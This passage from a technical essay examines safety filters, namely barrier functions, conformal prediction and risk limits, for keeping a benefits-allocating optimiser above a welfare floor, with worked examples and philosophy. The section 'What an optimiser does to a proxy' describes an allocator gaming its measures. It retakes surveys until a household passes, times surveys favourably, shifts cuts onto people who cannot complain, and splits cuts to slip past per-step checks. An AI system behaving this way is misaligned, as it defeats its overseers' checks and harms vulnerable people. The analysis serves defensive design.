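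A filter can enforce rules that are hard to write as equations. In a simulation, a robot had to pick up a block without knocking over its neighbours, and the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 runs. A real robot then had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Its policy was deliberately poor, and it spilled sweets in 73% of 15 runs without the filter and 26% with it. In three of the four remaining failures, it spilled only one sweet.

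The filter also worked with different colours of the same bag, but failed with two other kinds of sweets, whose bags were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the calculation of future danger may all contain errors. The world model must also learn from examples of failure, such as the 150 training demonstrations in which the robot spilled the sweets. As with the safety layer, an agency couldn't ethically create such examples.

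The method assumes that the observations contain the information that matters for safety. A later version, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), replaces the abrupt switch with smaller corrections but still assumes that failures can be recognised from the observations alone.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a safety filter on a hazard that an ordinary camera could not observe directly. A robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax went above 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an added thermal camera, it lifted the pan every time.

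Accuracy alone would have understated the problem. A classifier using the ordinary camera correctly judged whether the wax was overheating 87% of the time, but the wax was safe in most of the recordings. The ordinary image removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about safety, compared with 80% for the thermal image. An agency could similarly overrate a measure that is right about most households because most are fine.

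Kim and colleagues also trained a model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones, then removed the thermal camera. The robot now lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but often much too early. The training had taught it what to do about overheating, but it still couldn't detect when the wax was getting hot. An agency could similarly interview some households in depth and train a filter to predict the results from routine records. The filter might learn which kinds of help work but still not reliably identify who needs them.

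In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could see a spill only after it happened. Kim and colleagues set the filter's threshold to allow about 12% of spills. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the filter allowed 14%, both with the camera alone and with an added touch sensor. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of attempts and the filter with touch allowed 60%. Calibration controlled the risk in both cases, but the filter with less information blocked many more harmless actions.

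An acceptable overall error rate can also hide a dangerous gap. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian steered a simulated ball through a maze with a block visible only in camera images. They compared three ways of training a filter and calibrated each resulting filter to accept 2% of unsafe actions. The table shows the results of tests on recorded actions.

| What the filter reads | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted when the block caused the danger | Safe actions refused |
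|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| A latent state trained for planning and safety | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| A separate latent state trained only for safety | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The planner's latent state omitted the block, even though the images showed it. The filter met its overall target because it was good at avoiding walls. A welfare filter could likewise miss only 2% of all hardship but a much larger share of the hardship caused by domestic violence. This result, from one simulated environment, favours giving the filter its own measurements instead of the allocator's.

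Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, bring latent filters closer to welfare by applying them to language-model agents. One of their rules requires a shopping assistant to keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. They note that one latent state can correspond to several real situations, and the rule would then have to hold in all of them, but they use a single estimate for simplicity. Distress in a conversation is much harder to check than a bank balance and requires different methods.

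### What an optimiser does to a proxy

Another advantage of the insulin pump is that no part of it gains from a misleading glucose reading. A benefits allocator that scores higher by cutting services does gain when someone's answer overstates their wellbeing. The filter blocks cuts for people the measure shows to be close to the floor, which leaves the allocator to cut services for people whose difficulties the measure misses.

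An optimiser can exploit gaps in a measure just as it exploits errors in a model. Suppose the care of people with dementia is measured by a survey of their relatives, who are asleep at night. If the plans that withdraw night-time care save the most money without lowering survey scores, the optimiser will choose them, even if nobody designed it to exploit the gap.

An allocator that controls when people answer can exploit random error too. With the threshold of 6.11 from the earlier example, someone with a true score of 3.5 has about a 2% chance of passing each time they answer. If the allocator can ask ten times and keep the highest answer, the chance rises to 19%. Choosing the most favourable of ten questionnaires could have a similar effect. The agency therefore has to fix the questions and dates in advance and count every answer.

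The allocator can also change the survey answers. It could schedule the survey for the day after a payment, or send people a cheerful message just before they answer. More seriously, it could lead people to expect less from their lives. Households may misreport too, and correcting for suspected exaggeration would harm those who answer honestly.

People's answers can change even when nobody tries to influence them. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people living in lasting deprivation may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what seems out of reach. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, followed people who became disabled and estimated that they regained roughly 30% to 50% of the life satisfaction they had initially lost. Suppose a person's score falls from 7 to 3 after they lose the ability to leave home, then recovers half the drop and reaches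 5. If the filter's minimum is 4, the score is back in the allowed range, although the person still can't leave home.

Whether this person is still below the floor depends on what wellbeing is. If it is satisfaction with one's life, the recovery is real, and a filter that ignores it overrides the person's own judgement. Many disabled people object, with good reason, when others assume their lives are bad. If wellbeing is what people can do and be, as Sen held, the missing opportunities matter however satisfied the person feels. An agency can avoid part of this dispute by setting separate minimums for reported satisfaction and for conditions such as warmth, food and access to the outdoors.

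### Independent measures, complaints and interviews

Using several measures makes a proxy harder to exploit. Suppose each of three measures has a 5% chance of passing someone below the floor. If their errors are independent, all three will pass that person about once in 8,000 cases. But an abusive relative who controls the questionnaire, the bank account and the doctor's appointments can corrupt all three. Such shared errors matter more with an optimiser, because it tends to select plans that affect people whom every measure misses.

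The extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each measure wrongly flags 20% of people who are above the floor, requiring all three to pass flags 49% of them. The agency could require only two passes, which would reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss a problem that shows up in a single measure.

Wang and colleagues note that when a model evaluates another system, the value of its evidence depends on whether that evidence is sufficiently independent of the system. Collecting separate data costs more, but it can reveal problems that a filter trained on the allocator's own records would miss.

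Complaints provide information that questionnaires don't cover, and they can arrive long before the next survey. An agency can treat a complaint as grounds to suspend a cut until someone investigates. This protection is weakest for people who can't complain, fear losing their benefits or have come to accept their situation. An allocator that learns from complaint rates may shift cuts towards these people. Few complaints from a care home could mean that the residents are content, or that they are afraid to complain because the staff read their letters.

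Skilled interviewers can discover things that a score cannot capture, especially if they visit people at home and speak to them alone. Suppose an agency interviews a random 50 of its 1,000 households each month. If 5% of the households that pass the filter are really below the floor, the agency has about a 92% chance of finding at least one in the first month. But any particular household has only a 46% chance of being interviewed within a year. The agency can therefore learn that the filter is missing people long before it has interviewed most of them.

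## Guaranteeing a floor across a whole population

A filter that works from imperfect measurements and uncertain forecasts will sometimes let someone fall below the floor. An agency responsible for a million people therefore can't promise that nobody will, and has to choose a weaker promise. A claim such as "99.9% safe" could mean several things, each of which leaves different people exposed.

### Four promises

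In the table below, N is the number of people and P is probability. The shortfall sᵢ is the furthest that person i falls below the floor of 40 during the year, or zero if they never do. Any shortfall above zero is a breach.

| Promise | Formula | Who can lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Individual: each person is probably safe | P(sᵢ > 0) ≤ p for every i | Anyone unlucky, with no limit on how many are unlucky in the same year |
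| Joint: everyone is probably safe at once | P(sᵢ = 0 for every i) ≥ 1 − δ | Everyone, in the rare year when the promise fails |
| Share: nearly everyone is safe | (number of people with sᵢ > 0) / N ≤ ε | The same people every year, however far they fall |
| Tail: the worst-off do not fall far on average | CVaR(s) ≤ c | A few people far below the floor, if the rest of the worst-off are close to it |

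CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure that banks use for large losses. Here it is the average shortfall of the worst-off share β of the population:

CVaR(s) = the minimum over z of  z + (1/βN) × Σ max(sᵢ − z, 0)

If βN is a whole number, this is the average of the βN largest shortfalls. An optimiser can use the longer formula without first sorting everyone by shortfall.

Suppose an agency with a million people sets β at 0.1% and c at 5 points. The worst-off thousand people may then average up to 5 points below the floor. The agency could meet this limit by leaving 125 people at a welfare score of 0 and the other 875 at the floor of 40. Of the four promises, only this one accounts for how far people fall below the floor, but it still lets one person's higher welfare offset another's destitution within the worst-off group.

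The joint guarantee implies the individual one, because no person's risk of falling below the floor can exceed the risk that at least one person does. But it allows the risk to be uneven. With δ at 1%, one person could face a 1% risk while everyone else faces none.

### The arithmetic for a million people

A risk of 0.1% a year sounds small to one person. Across a million people it means 1,000 expected breaches a year. If people's risks are independent, the chance that nobody falls is:

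(1 − p)^N = 0.999^1,000,000

If each of a million people independently has a 0.1% chance of falling below the floor in a year, the chance that no one does is less than one in 10⁴³⁴. For a 99% chance of a year without a breach, each person's risk has to be about 0.01 / 1,000,000, or one in 100 million.

Nobody could confirm such a rate from records. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no breach in n person-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than p, the agency needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires n to be about 3/p. For a rate of one in 100 million, that is 300 million person-years without a breach, or three centuries of records for the whole population. One breach would raise the requirement to about 470 million person-years. For a rate of 0.1%, 3,000 person-years without a breach are enough.

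An agency that wants to make the joint promise therefore has to derive it from a model.

### What a barrier function can prove about random shocks

The corrected barrier condition that van Wijk used for an investor guarantees safety with probability 1, but it assumes that the filter can react at every instant. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) bounds the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps when decisions are made at fixed intervals.

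Let hₖ be a person's margin above the floor in month k, and M the largest margin possible. The filter ensures that, on average, at least a share α of the margin remains the next month:

E[hₖ₊₁] ≥ α × hₖ

(This α is what 1 − α was in the earlier barrier condition, so a value close to 1 now means a cautious filter.) The proof rests on Ville's inequality, which concerns any quantity that is never negative and never expected to rise. A gambler who starts with 1 euro and plays fair games without borrowing has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding more than 10 euros. In the simplest case of the theorem, the quantity to follow amounts to:

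Wₖ = M − α^(K−k) × hₖ

1. Wₖ is never negative, because hₖ can't exceed M.
2. Wₖ is not expected to rise. Next month's expected value is at most M − α^(K−k−1) × αhₖ, which equals Wₖ.
3. If the person falls below the floor in month k, then hₖ is negative and Wₖ is greater than M.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that W ever exceeds M is at most W₀/M. Since W₀ = M − α^K × h₀, this gives:

P(breach within K months) ≤ 1 − (h₀/M) × α^K

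If the scale ends at 100 and the floor is 40, M is 100 − 40 = 60. A person with a score of 94 has h₀/M = (94 − 40)/60 = 0.9. With α = 0.999, the bound is 1 − 0.9 × 0.988, or about 11%, over twelve months and 51% over fifty years.

For a million people who all start at 94, the bound allows about 110,000 breaches a year, even though hardly anyone in a real population is that well off. Lowering the bound to one breach per 100 million people a year would require everyone to start within a millionth of a point of the maximum score.

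The bound is this loose because the filter's condition restricts only averages. An allocator could give the person at 94 a 90% chance of rising to 100 and a 10% chance of dropping just below 40. Their expected margin would stay almost the same, so the filter would allow the gamble. Any bound that follows from the condition alone has to cover this case.

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, exclude such gambles by adding two assumptions: the margin never lands more than D points below its expected value, and its standard deviation in any month is at most σ. A result called Freedman's inequality then gives a bound that is often much tighter:

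P(breach within K months) ≤ (v / (a + v))^(a+v) × e^a, where a = α^K × h₀/D and v = K × σ²/D²

The table compares the two bounds over twelve months with α = 0.999, D = 5 and σ = 2.

| Welfare now | Bound from Ville's inequality | Bound from Freedman's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | 11% | 0.0002% |
| 60 | 67% | 7% |
| 45 | 92% | 80% |

The improvement is very large for people far from the floor and small for those close to it. It also assumes that nobody's welfare ever falls more than 5 points below its forecast, and a bereavement or an eviction would break that assumption. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames tested their bound on a simulated walking robot, where an engineer can put a credible limit on each disturbance. The 2023 paper notes that if shocks have no upper limit, the system will eventually leave any bounded safe set, however small the chance in a given month.

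### When everyone falls at once

A recession, a pandemic or a cold winter affects many people at once. Suppose a severe recession has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would put a tenth of the population below the floor, and that nobody falls below it otherwise. Each person's yearly risk is 1% × 10% = 0.1%, the same as before.

| | Independent risks | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk to each person | 0.1% | 0.1% |
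| Average number of breaches a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Breaches in most years | 940 to 1,060 | 0 |
| Chance of a year with no breach | Practically zero | 99% |
| Breaches in a recession year | Not applicable | 100,000 |

The agency in the second column keeps the individual promise in both cases, but it can handle about a thousand emergencies a year, not 100,000 at once. It also keeps the joint promise at 99%, even though each person's risk is 100,000 times higher than independence would allow. Correlation makes the joint promise easier to keep because breaches that happen together affect fewer years.

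A joint limit would therefore reward an optimiser for concentrating harm in rare disasters. The optimiser might pay every household from one fund that fails once a century, rather than from many separate funds, one of which fails most years. A limit on the share of people in breach favours the separate funds. If that limit is 1%, the single fund far exceeds it in the year it fails, while the separate funds always stay well below it.

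Shared shocks also make records misleading. Ten years of data on a million people give the agency 10 million person-years, but only ten observations of the risk from shared shocks. There is a 90% chance that those ten years include no recession. If they include none, someone who treated the person-years as independent would be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 3 in 10 million, when it is really 1 in 1,000.

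### Constraining the whole distribution

Engineers who steer large groups of robots often give up tracking each one and describe the group by its distribution, which records the share of robots in each region. In physics, this approach is called a mean-field approximation. Wu Fung and Nurbekyan (2024), in *Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions*, apply barrier functions to the distribution itself. If ρ is the distribution and H(ρ) is zero or positive when the group as a whole is safe, the filter enforces:

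rate of change of H(ρ) ≥ −α(H(ρ))

This is the ordinary barrier condition applied to a population instead of a person, and the proof that H stays non-negative is almost the same. The mean-field version takes less computation because it needs only one constraint, while keeping every pair of n robots apart requires about n², or about a million for a thousand robots. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026) likewise describes a filter whose size doesn't depend on the number of robots.

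For a welfare floor, H could be ε minus the share of people below 40. Suppose ε is 1%, 0.2% of a million people are currently below the floor, and the filter lets the margin shrink by half each month. The margin is 0.8 percentage points and may fall to 0.4 this month, so the share below the floor may rise to 0.6%. An allocator may therefore push another 4,000 people below the floor, or lift the 2,000 who are there now and push down 6,000 others. Both plans satisfy the constraint, so the allocator will tend to abandon the people who cost the most to help.

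*Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (Gao, Pascual and colleagues, 2026) proves that keeping the share of a swarm in a forbidden region at or below ε is equivalent to a randomly drawn robot being safe with probability at least 1 − ε. For interchangeable robots, this may be all an engineer needs. For people, a 99% chance that a randomly drawn person is safe is easy to mistake for a 99% chance for each person. If the same 10,000 people out of a million are below the floor all year, a randomly drawn person still has a 99% chance of being safe, but those 10,000 have none.

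The same confusion arises whenever an agency estimates personal risk from population figures. It may tell a woman that her risk is 1% because 1% of people with similar records fell below the floor last year. Her own risk could be close to 0% or close to 100%, depending on facts missing from the records.

Gao and colleagues also allow barriers whose values are functions instead of single numbers, so one condition can limit the density of the swarm at every point in space. An agency could use this to set a separate limit for every district, or for every level of welfare below 40. This comes closer to protecting each person but still doesn't guarantee it, because a single person has no weight in a continuous distribution.

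Mean-field barriers also assume that everyone responds to help in the same way and that the same policy applies to everyone in the same state. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung (2026) keep both assumptions in *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions*, which extends the method to delayed effects, where an action changes the protected quantity only indirectly, as acceleration changes position. They simulated 100 robots avoiding an obstacle and following a moving target, and they state that the results show the constraints being enforced for the population but do not establish a minimum distance between every pair of robots. Their theory also does not guarantee that a permitted action exists in every situation the swarm might reach.

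An agency may not need the mean-field approximation, because a floor requires one inequality per person, not one per pair of people. A million minimum grants and a single budget make a large but simple quadratic program, which an ordinary computer can solve quickly. The approximation makes more sense when one person's safety depends on other people, as it does with infections or overcrowding.

### The same one per cent every year

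A share promise needs a way to predict who will be safe, and a popular one is conformal prediction. It turns any forecast into a range that contains the true outcome with a chosen frequency. For the floor, only the lower end of the range matters:

1. The agency forecasts the welfare of 999 past households with a model trained on other data.
2. It records how far each household's actual welfare fell short of its forecast, counting better results as negative.
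3. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the 990th, say 12 points.
4. From then on, the filter approves a plan for a household only if its forecast welfare minus 12 is at least 40.

A new household has at least a 99% chance of ending up above its lower limit, whatever the quality of the forecasting model. A poor model produces a larger margin than 12. The proof requires the new household to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of old and new cases is equally likely. An optimiser that searches for plans with favourable forecasts breaks this condition, because the plans it selects are no longer typical.

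Even when the condition holds, 99% is an average over households. Suppose 1% of households care for a severely disabled child, and the model always underestimates their costs by the equivalent of more than 12 points. If the method misses all of these families every year and nobody else, it still meets the 99% target exactly.

Under this pattern, a million households would have 100,000 misses over ten years, with 10,000 households having ten misses each. If the misses fell at random, the total would be about the same, but about 9.6% of households would have at least one miss and only 0.4% would have more than one. A yearly report on coverage would be identical in both cases.

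*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proves that a single cut-off gives a group nearly the promised coverage if the group's errors, after adjustment for the information the model has about each case, are distributed much like those of the whole population. The families with disabled children do not meet this condition, and the agency would discover this only if it recorded which families have disabled children.

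One repair is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group. For 99% coverage, each group needs at least 99 past households, and with exactly 99 the cut-off is the largest error recorded in that group. If the agency divides people by ten yes-or-no characteristics, it has 1,024 groups and needs at least 101,376 records, spread evenly across them. With twenty characteristics, there would be more groups than people. As with minimum approval rates, the misses inside each group can still fall on the same people every year.

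Another repair is to limit repeated breaches directly, for example with a rule that nobody may fall below the floor in two successive years. The filter can enforce this by applying a much stricter cut-off to anyone who fell below the floor last year. The rule protects people whom no list of groups would have identified, but only after the first breach has harmed them. The agency must also follow the same people over time. To be 95% confident that no more than one person in 10,000 suffers two breaches in a row, it would have to follow 30,000 people for two years and find nobody who had. People who lose their homes are among the hardest to follow, so missing records can make the result look better than it is.

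### Coverage when conditions change

A fixed cut-off can fail when the mix of households changes, even if the model predicts as well as before for each household. Suppose 90% of households are easy to predict, with a miss rate of 0.5%, and the other 10% are hard, with a miss rate of 5.5%, so the overall rate is 1%. If a recession raises the hard share to 30%, the overall rate doubles to 2%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this failure and reweights past data to match the new mix.

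Adaptive conformal inference needs no knowledge of what has changed. It adjusts the margin q after each outcome:

next q = q + η × (miss − target)

Here "miss" is 1 if the household ended below its lower limit and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 1% and η = 10 points, a miss widens the margin by 9.9 points and each success narrows it by 0.1. A margin of 12 would jump to 21.9 after a miss and take 99 successes to return to 12. The wider margin protects later households but doesn't help the one that fell below its limit.

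For errors between 0 and 100 points, a standard result, restated by Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, limits the number of misses in T decisions to:

target × T + (100 + η)/η

With η = 10, the second term is 11. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary. Over a million decisions it allows 10,011 misses, almost exactly the promised 1%. If the agency runs the method separately for one household, with one decision a month, the bound allows 11 misses in a year. Pooling people makes the average reliable, but the guarantee then doesn't apply to any particular person.

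In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) build this adjustment into a runtime filter. The filter estimates how safe each proposed action is, checks the estimate against information available one step later, and applies a stricter threshold if it overestimated safety. In simulated driving and navigation tasks, it had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold. Huriot and colleagues call the result a "soft safety guarantee". The guarantee limits the long-run share of approved actions whose outcome the learned model scores as unsafe. It doesn't cover harms the model fails to detect or certify that the fallback action is safe.

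Gui and colleagues show that a tight limit on the long-run average can force a method further from ideal behaviour. In 10,000 decisions with a 1% target, even a perfectly calibrated method will have about 100 misses, give or take 10, by chance. If the rules require the total to stay within 3 of 100, the method must keep changing its margin to cancel out chance variation. Two identical households could then get different protection because of what happened to the people before them. Gui and colleagues prove that if the permitted deviation of the average over T decisions shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can meet the limit and still match the rate of ordinary conformal prediction when conditions are stable. If the permitted deviation shrinks faster, the required departures from ideal behaviour grow at a higher rate.

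An agency can avoid much of this penalty because it has no reason to object to too few breaches. Gui and colleagues extend their result to cases where the upper and lower limits differ, and the looser one determines the rate. An agency can therefore set a strict upper limit on breaches, with no real lower limit, and avoid the extra penalty.

None of these methods can anticipate a sudden shift. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) explains that the method must set its range before the outcome appears, so a shift at that moment can make a miss almost certain. The paper therefore aims to control the average rate of misses, either over all periods so far or over a recent window. A three-month average would show a bad winter that a ten-year average hides, but only afterwards.

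*Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines adaptation with separate coverage for each group. In its simulations, several existing methods that had worked well under stable conditions failed to maintain coverage for the worst-covered group after a shift, because their adjustments were too small. The proposed method kept every group within 3% of the target, and in one test its ranges were half as wide as those of the best alternative. That tolerance is still large for a welfare floor, because a group with a 99% target and 96% actual coverage has four times as many misses as the agency promised.

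### Adding up permitted risks

Each of these methods replaces an absolute rule with a threshold, so the filter may approve an action if the chance of a breach is small enough. Philosophers have debated whether a right can work this way. A threshold looks like the natural compromise between forbidding every action that might violate the right, which would rule out almost everything, and forbidding only actions certain to violate it, which would rule out almost nothing.

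Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that applying an absolute rule through a probability threshold gives conflicting verdicts. They imagine a skier about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a bystander who can save them only by shooting the skier. On the absolutist view they examine, the bystander may shoot a skier who means to kill, but may never shoot an innocent one, however many lives this would save. The bystander isn't sure which kind of skier this is, so suppose the threshold for shooting is 95% confidence that the skier means to kill.

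Now a second skier threatens ten other people. The bystander is 96% confident about each skier, and the two judgements are independent. Each shooting passes the threshold, so the theory permits each one considered on its own. But the bystander can be only 0.96 × 0.96 = 92% confident that neither skier is innocent, which is below the threshold, so the theory forbids shooting both.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, a 2008 reply to Jackson and Smith, argues that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately, on the grounds that a constraint against killing protects individuals. Each skier has a claim not to be shot without sufficient evidence of guilt, but nobody has a claim that the bystander make no mistake about anyone. Shooting both skiers is then permissible, and the conflict disappears. The difficulty is that the bystander may also shoot a hundred such skiers,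 although there is a 98% chance that at least one is innocent.

Another reply applies the threshold to everything the agent will do, so that an act is permissible only as part of a permissible plan. This restores consistency, but whether the bystander may save the second group now depends on whether the first group needed saving. A third reply accepts that two acts can each be permissible but impermissible together. People already reason this way about lotteries, where it is sensible to believe that each ticket will lose, but not that all of them will.

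Giving up thresholds and weighing expected harms instead would also avoid the conflict, but a large enough benefit could then outweigh the right, just as it could outweigh the penalty for breaching the floor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists absolute constraints among what expected utility theory may not easily accommodate. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* defends theories with such constraints, arguing that critics have conflated several types, and proves formal results about which types are possible.

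A filter with any risk limit has the same problem, because its verdict depends on how a programmer grouped the decisions. Suppose the limit is 1% and the allocator proposes cuts for two people, each with an independent 0.8% chance of pushing that person below the floor. A filter that checks one person at a time approves both cuts, but one that treats the month's plan as a single action rejects it, because the chance of at least one breach is about 1.6%.

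A filter that checks each person separately also needs a limit on the share of people in breach. Individualists favour separate checks, which are a reasonable way to read an individual right, and applying the 1% limit to the whole population would block almost any change in policy. But if each person's risk is 0.8%, the filter would approve the same cut for a million people, and about 8,000 of them would fall below the floor. The agency would know that thousands of breaches would follow, even if each person could have accepted the risk in return for some benefit.

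Individualism does not support checking one step at a time, which lets small risks add up as they do under a probabilistic shield. A monthly risk of 0.8% becomes 9.2% over a year, and all of it falls on one person whose claim stays the same throughout. An optimiser can also easily get around step-by-step checks by replacing one large cut that carries an 8% risk with ten small ones that each carry a risk below 1%.

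The filter must therefore track the total risk it has imposed on each person. A yearly allowance of 1%, spread evenly, is about 0.08% a month. The agency must also decide when the total resets. If a 1% allowance renews every January, a person could face a 39% chance of at least one breach over fifty years. A lifetime allowance of 1% could run out in a person's twenties, after which the filter could not approve any further risk for them.

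## Deciding what the filter does when rules conflict or resources run short

Once a person's risk allowance is used up, there may be no available action that passes the filter's check, even though the next payment is still due. A shortage of resources causes this problem more often. Suppose the agency that supports Ana and Ben has its monthly budget cut from 4 units to 2.5. Ana starts 4 units above her floor and loses 1 unit a month without help, while Ben starts 1 unit above his and loses 2. Holding both steady takes 3 units a month, so their combined margin of 5 shrinks by at least 0.5 a month. After ten months the margin is gone, and in month 11 at least one of them must be below the floor, whatever the filter does.

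### When no plan passes the check

The optimiser's output is still (2.5, 0), which gives everything to Ana. With α = 1, the quadratic program changes this to (1.5, 1) in the first month, which brings Ben down to his floor, and to (0.5, 2) in each of the next nine months. Ana's margin rises to 4.5, then falls by half a unit a month and reaches zero at the end of month 10.

In month 11, Ana needs at least 1 unit and Ben at least 2, but the two grants can't total more than 2.5. No plan meets all three conditions, so the program reports that the problem is infeasible and returns no grants. A more cautious filter with α = 0.5 gets this result in month 10, although one plan would still keep both people at their floors for another month.

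The outcome then depends on how a programmer wrote the error handling. If the software pays nothing, Ana falls 1 unit below her floor and Ben falls 2 below his. If it repeats last month's plan, Ana falls 0.5 below. If it lets the proposal through unfiltered, Ben falls 2 below and Ana ends the month 1.5 above. A designer who wants to make this choice deliberately has several options.

| Response in month 11 | Plan (Ana, Ben) | Who falls below the floor |
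|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the total shortfall | (1, 1.5) | Ben, by 0.5 |
| Large penalty on squared shortfalls | (0.75, 1.75) | Both, by 0.25 each |
| Strict priority to Ana | (1, 1.5) | Ben, by 0.5 |
| Strict priority to Ben | (0.5, 2) | Ana, by 0.5 |
| Smallest relaxation of the rules | Any split from (0.5, 2) to (1, 1.5) | Either or both, by 0.5 in total |
| Lottery | (0.5, 2) or (1, 1.5) | One of them, by 0.5 |
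| Decision by an official | Up to the official | At least one of them, by 0.5 or more in total |

### Penalties and priorities

Slack variables let each person fall short at a price. The filter solves:

minimise ½‖u − u_task‖² + p × (s_A + s_B)  subject to  u_A ≥ 1 − s_A  and  u_B ≥ 2 − s_B

Here s_A and s_B are the two shortfalls, which can't be negative, and the budget limit still applies. With p = 1, the filter returns (2, 0.5), which leaves Ben 1.5 units below his floor. With p = 3 or more, it returns (1, 1.5). Raising p further doesn't help Ben, because every split from (0.5, 2) to (1, 1.5) has the same total shortfall and (1, 1.5) is the closest to the proposal. Ben bears the whole shortfall because the proposal gives Ana more.

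Squaring the shortfalls penalizes one large shortfall more than two small ones with the same total, so with a very large penalty weight the filter divides the loss almost equally. But squaring also permits small shortfalls when nobody has to fall short. In the first month Ben needs 1 unit to stay at his floor, and the budget can easily cover it, but with a weight of 10 on the squared shortfalls the filter gives him only 0.91.

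Whether equal division is better depends on how falling below the floor harms people. If the harm grows with the depth of the shortfall, two small losses may be easier to bear than one large one. If any shortfall leads to a missed rent payment and eviction, equal division causes two evictions instead of one.

A strict order of priority fully protects the person at the top, but the other person falls another half unit every month and is 6 units below the floor after a year. Giving priority each month to whoever is lower produces growing swings when α = 1. If Ben falls 0.5 units below the floor in month 11, bringing him back in month 12 takes the whole budget and drops Ana 1 unit below. Bringing her back in month 13 drops Ben 1.5 units below.

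*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) gives each duty a priority level and a weight. A duty always overrides those at lower levels, while weights at the same level add up, so three duties of weight 1 can match one of weight 3. If Ben's floor had a higher level than everyone else's, the agency would let a hundred people fall below their floors before it took anything from him. If all the floors shared a level, those of enough other people could together outweigh his.

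### The smallest relaxation

Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, divide the rules into those that a controller must never break and those that it may relax in a conflict. Each negotiable rule φ gets an allowance δ, so its robustness score can fall as low as −δ. Their method then works in two stages:

1. It finds the smallest total of these allowances that makes some plan possible.
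2. It compares plans within or slightly above that total by their consequences, and discards any plan that another plan beats on one measure and at least matches on the rest.

For Ana and Ben, the budget is non-negotiable and the two floors are negotiable. The smallest total relaxation is 0.5, but Wu and Lyu note that several plans can usually achieve the minimum. Comparing consequences doesn't decide between the plans here either, since anything that helps Ana hurts Ben. In their experiments, Wu and Lyu choose the remaining plan closest to what an ordinary controller would have done. If the optimiser were that controller, the agency would return to (1, 1.5), and Ben would bear the shortfall again.

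Wu and Lyu's two simulated driving scenarios show why the smallest breach may not be the least harmful. In one, a car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. The smallest relaxation moves the car slightly into the emergency lane, but the second stage chooses a plan that breaks the lane rule by more and gets the car out of danger faster. In the other, an ambulance approaches from behind just as a pedestrian steps out in front. The controller is allowed to relax the required 2-metre distance from the pedestrian, but not to leave the drivable area. Wu and Lyu therefore treat a rule that protects a person as negotiable, so the protection it gives depends on how the second stage measures risk.

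One method calculates the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision times its severity times the person's vulnerability, which is about 0.9 for a pedestrian and 0.4 for someone in a car. An agency could set similar vulnerability numbers for frail and healthy people. If Ben's number were higher, minimising the weighted total would leave Ana short instead. The method makes this choice explicit, but someone still has to justify the numbers.

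### Lotteries and human decisions

A lottery prevents the optimiser's objective from determining who loses. It suits goods that the agency can't divide, such as a place in a care home. A single draw for the whole year would leave the loser 6 units below the floor. Monthly draws spread the loss more evenly on average, but there is still about a 15% chance that one person loses at least nine of the twelve draws and ends the year at least 4.5 units below the floor.

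An official who takes over the case has the same 2.5 units to spend. Handing over helps if the official has information that the filter lacks, such as that Ana's sister can support her for a while, or can obtain more money. Either takes time, but the filter can calculate in month 1 that the combined margin will last ten months at most. If it alerts the official then, instead of waiting until month 11, the official has ten months to find another 0.5 units a month.

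Lowering the floors would only postpone the problem. A lower floor could last forever in the resource economy described earlier, but Ana and Ben need 3 units a month to hold steady at any level. Lowering both floors by 1 unit adds 2 units to the combined margin, which delays the problem by four months.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

Many machines can fall back on doing nothing because the danger comes from their own movement. But Ben's situation gets worse by 2 units a month if the agency does nothing. Doing nothing also harms a patient who needs dialysis or a tenant whose benefit pays the rent.

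Stopping can also be dangerous when other people need a machine to move. Wu and Lyu cite press reports of robotaxis that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. They describe how a controller can freeze a vehicle like this when it finds no plan that satisfies all its rules.

In a benefits office, "do nothing" is also ambiguous. It could mean making no change to a payment or making no payment. A filter that blocks a whole payment run because one entry fails a check has done nothing in the second sense, and everyone on the list goes unpaid. A fallback for people who depend on an agency should meet stricter conditions:

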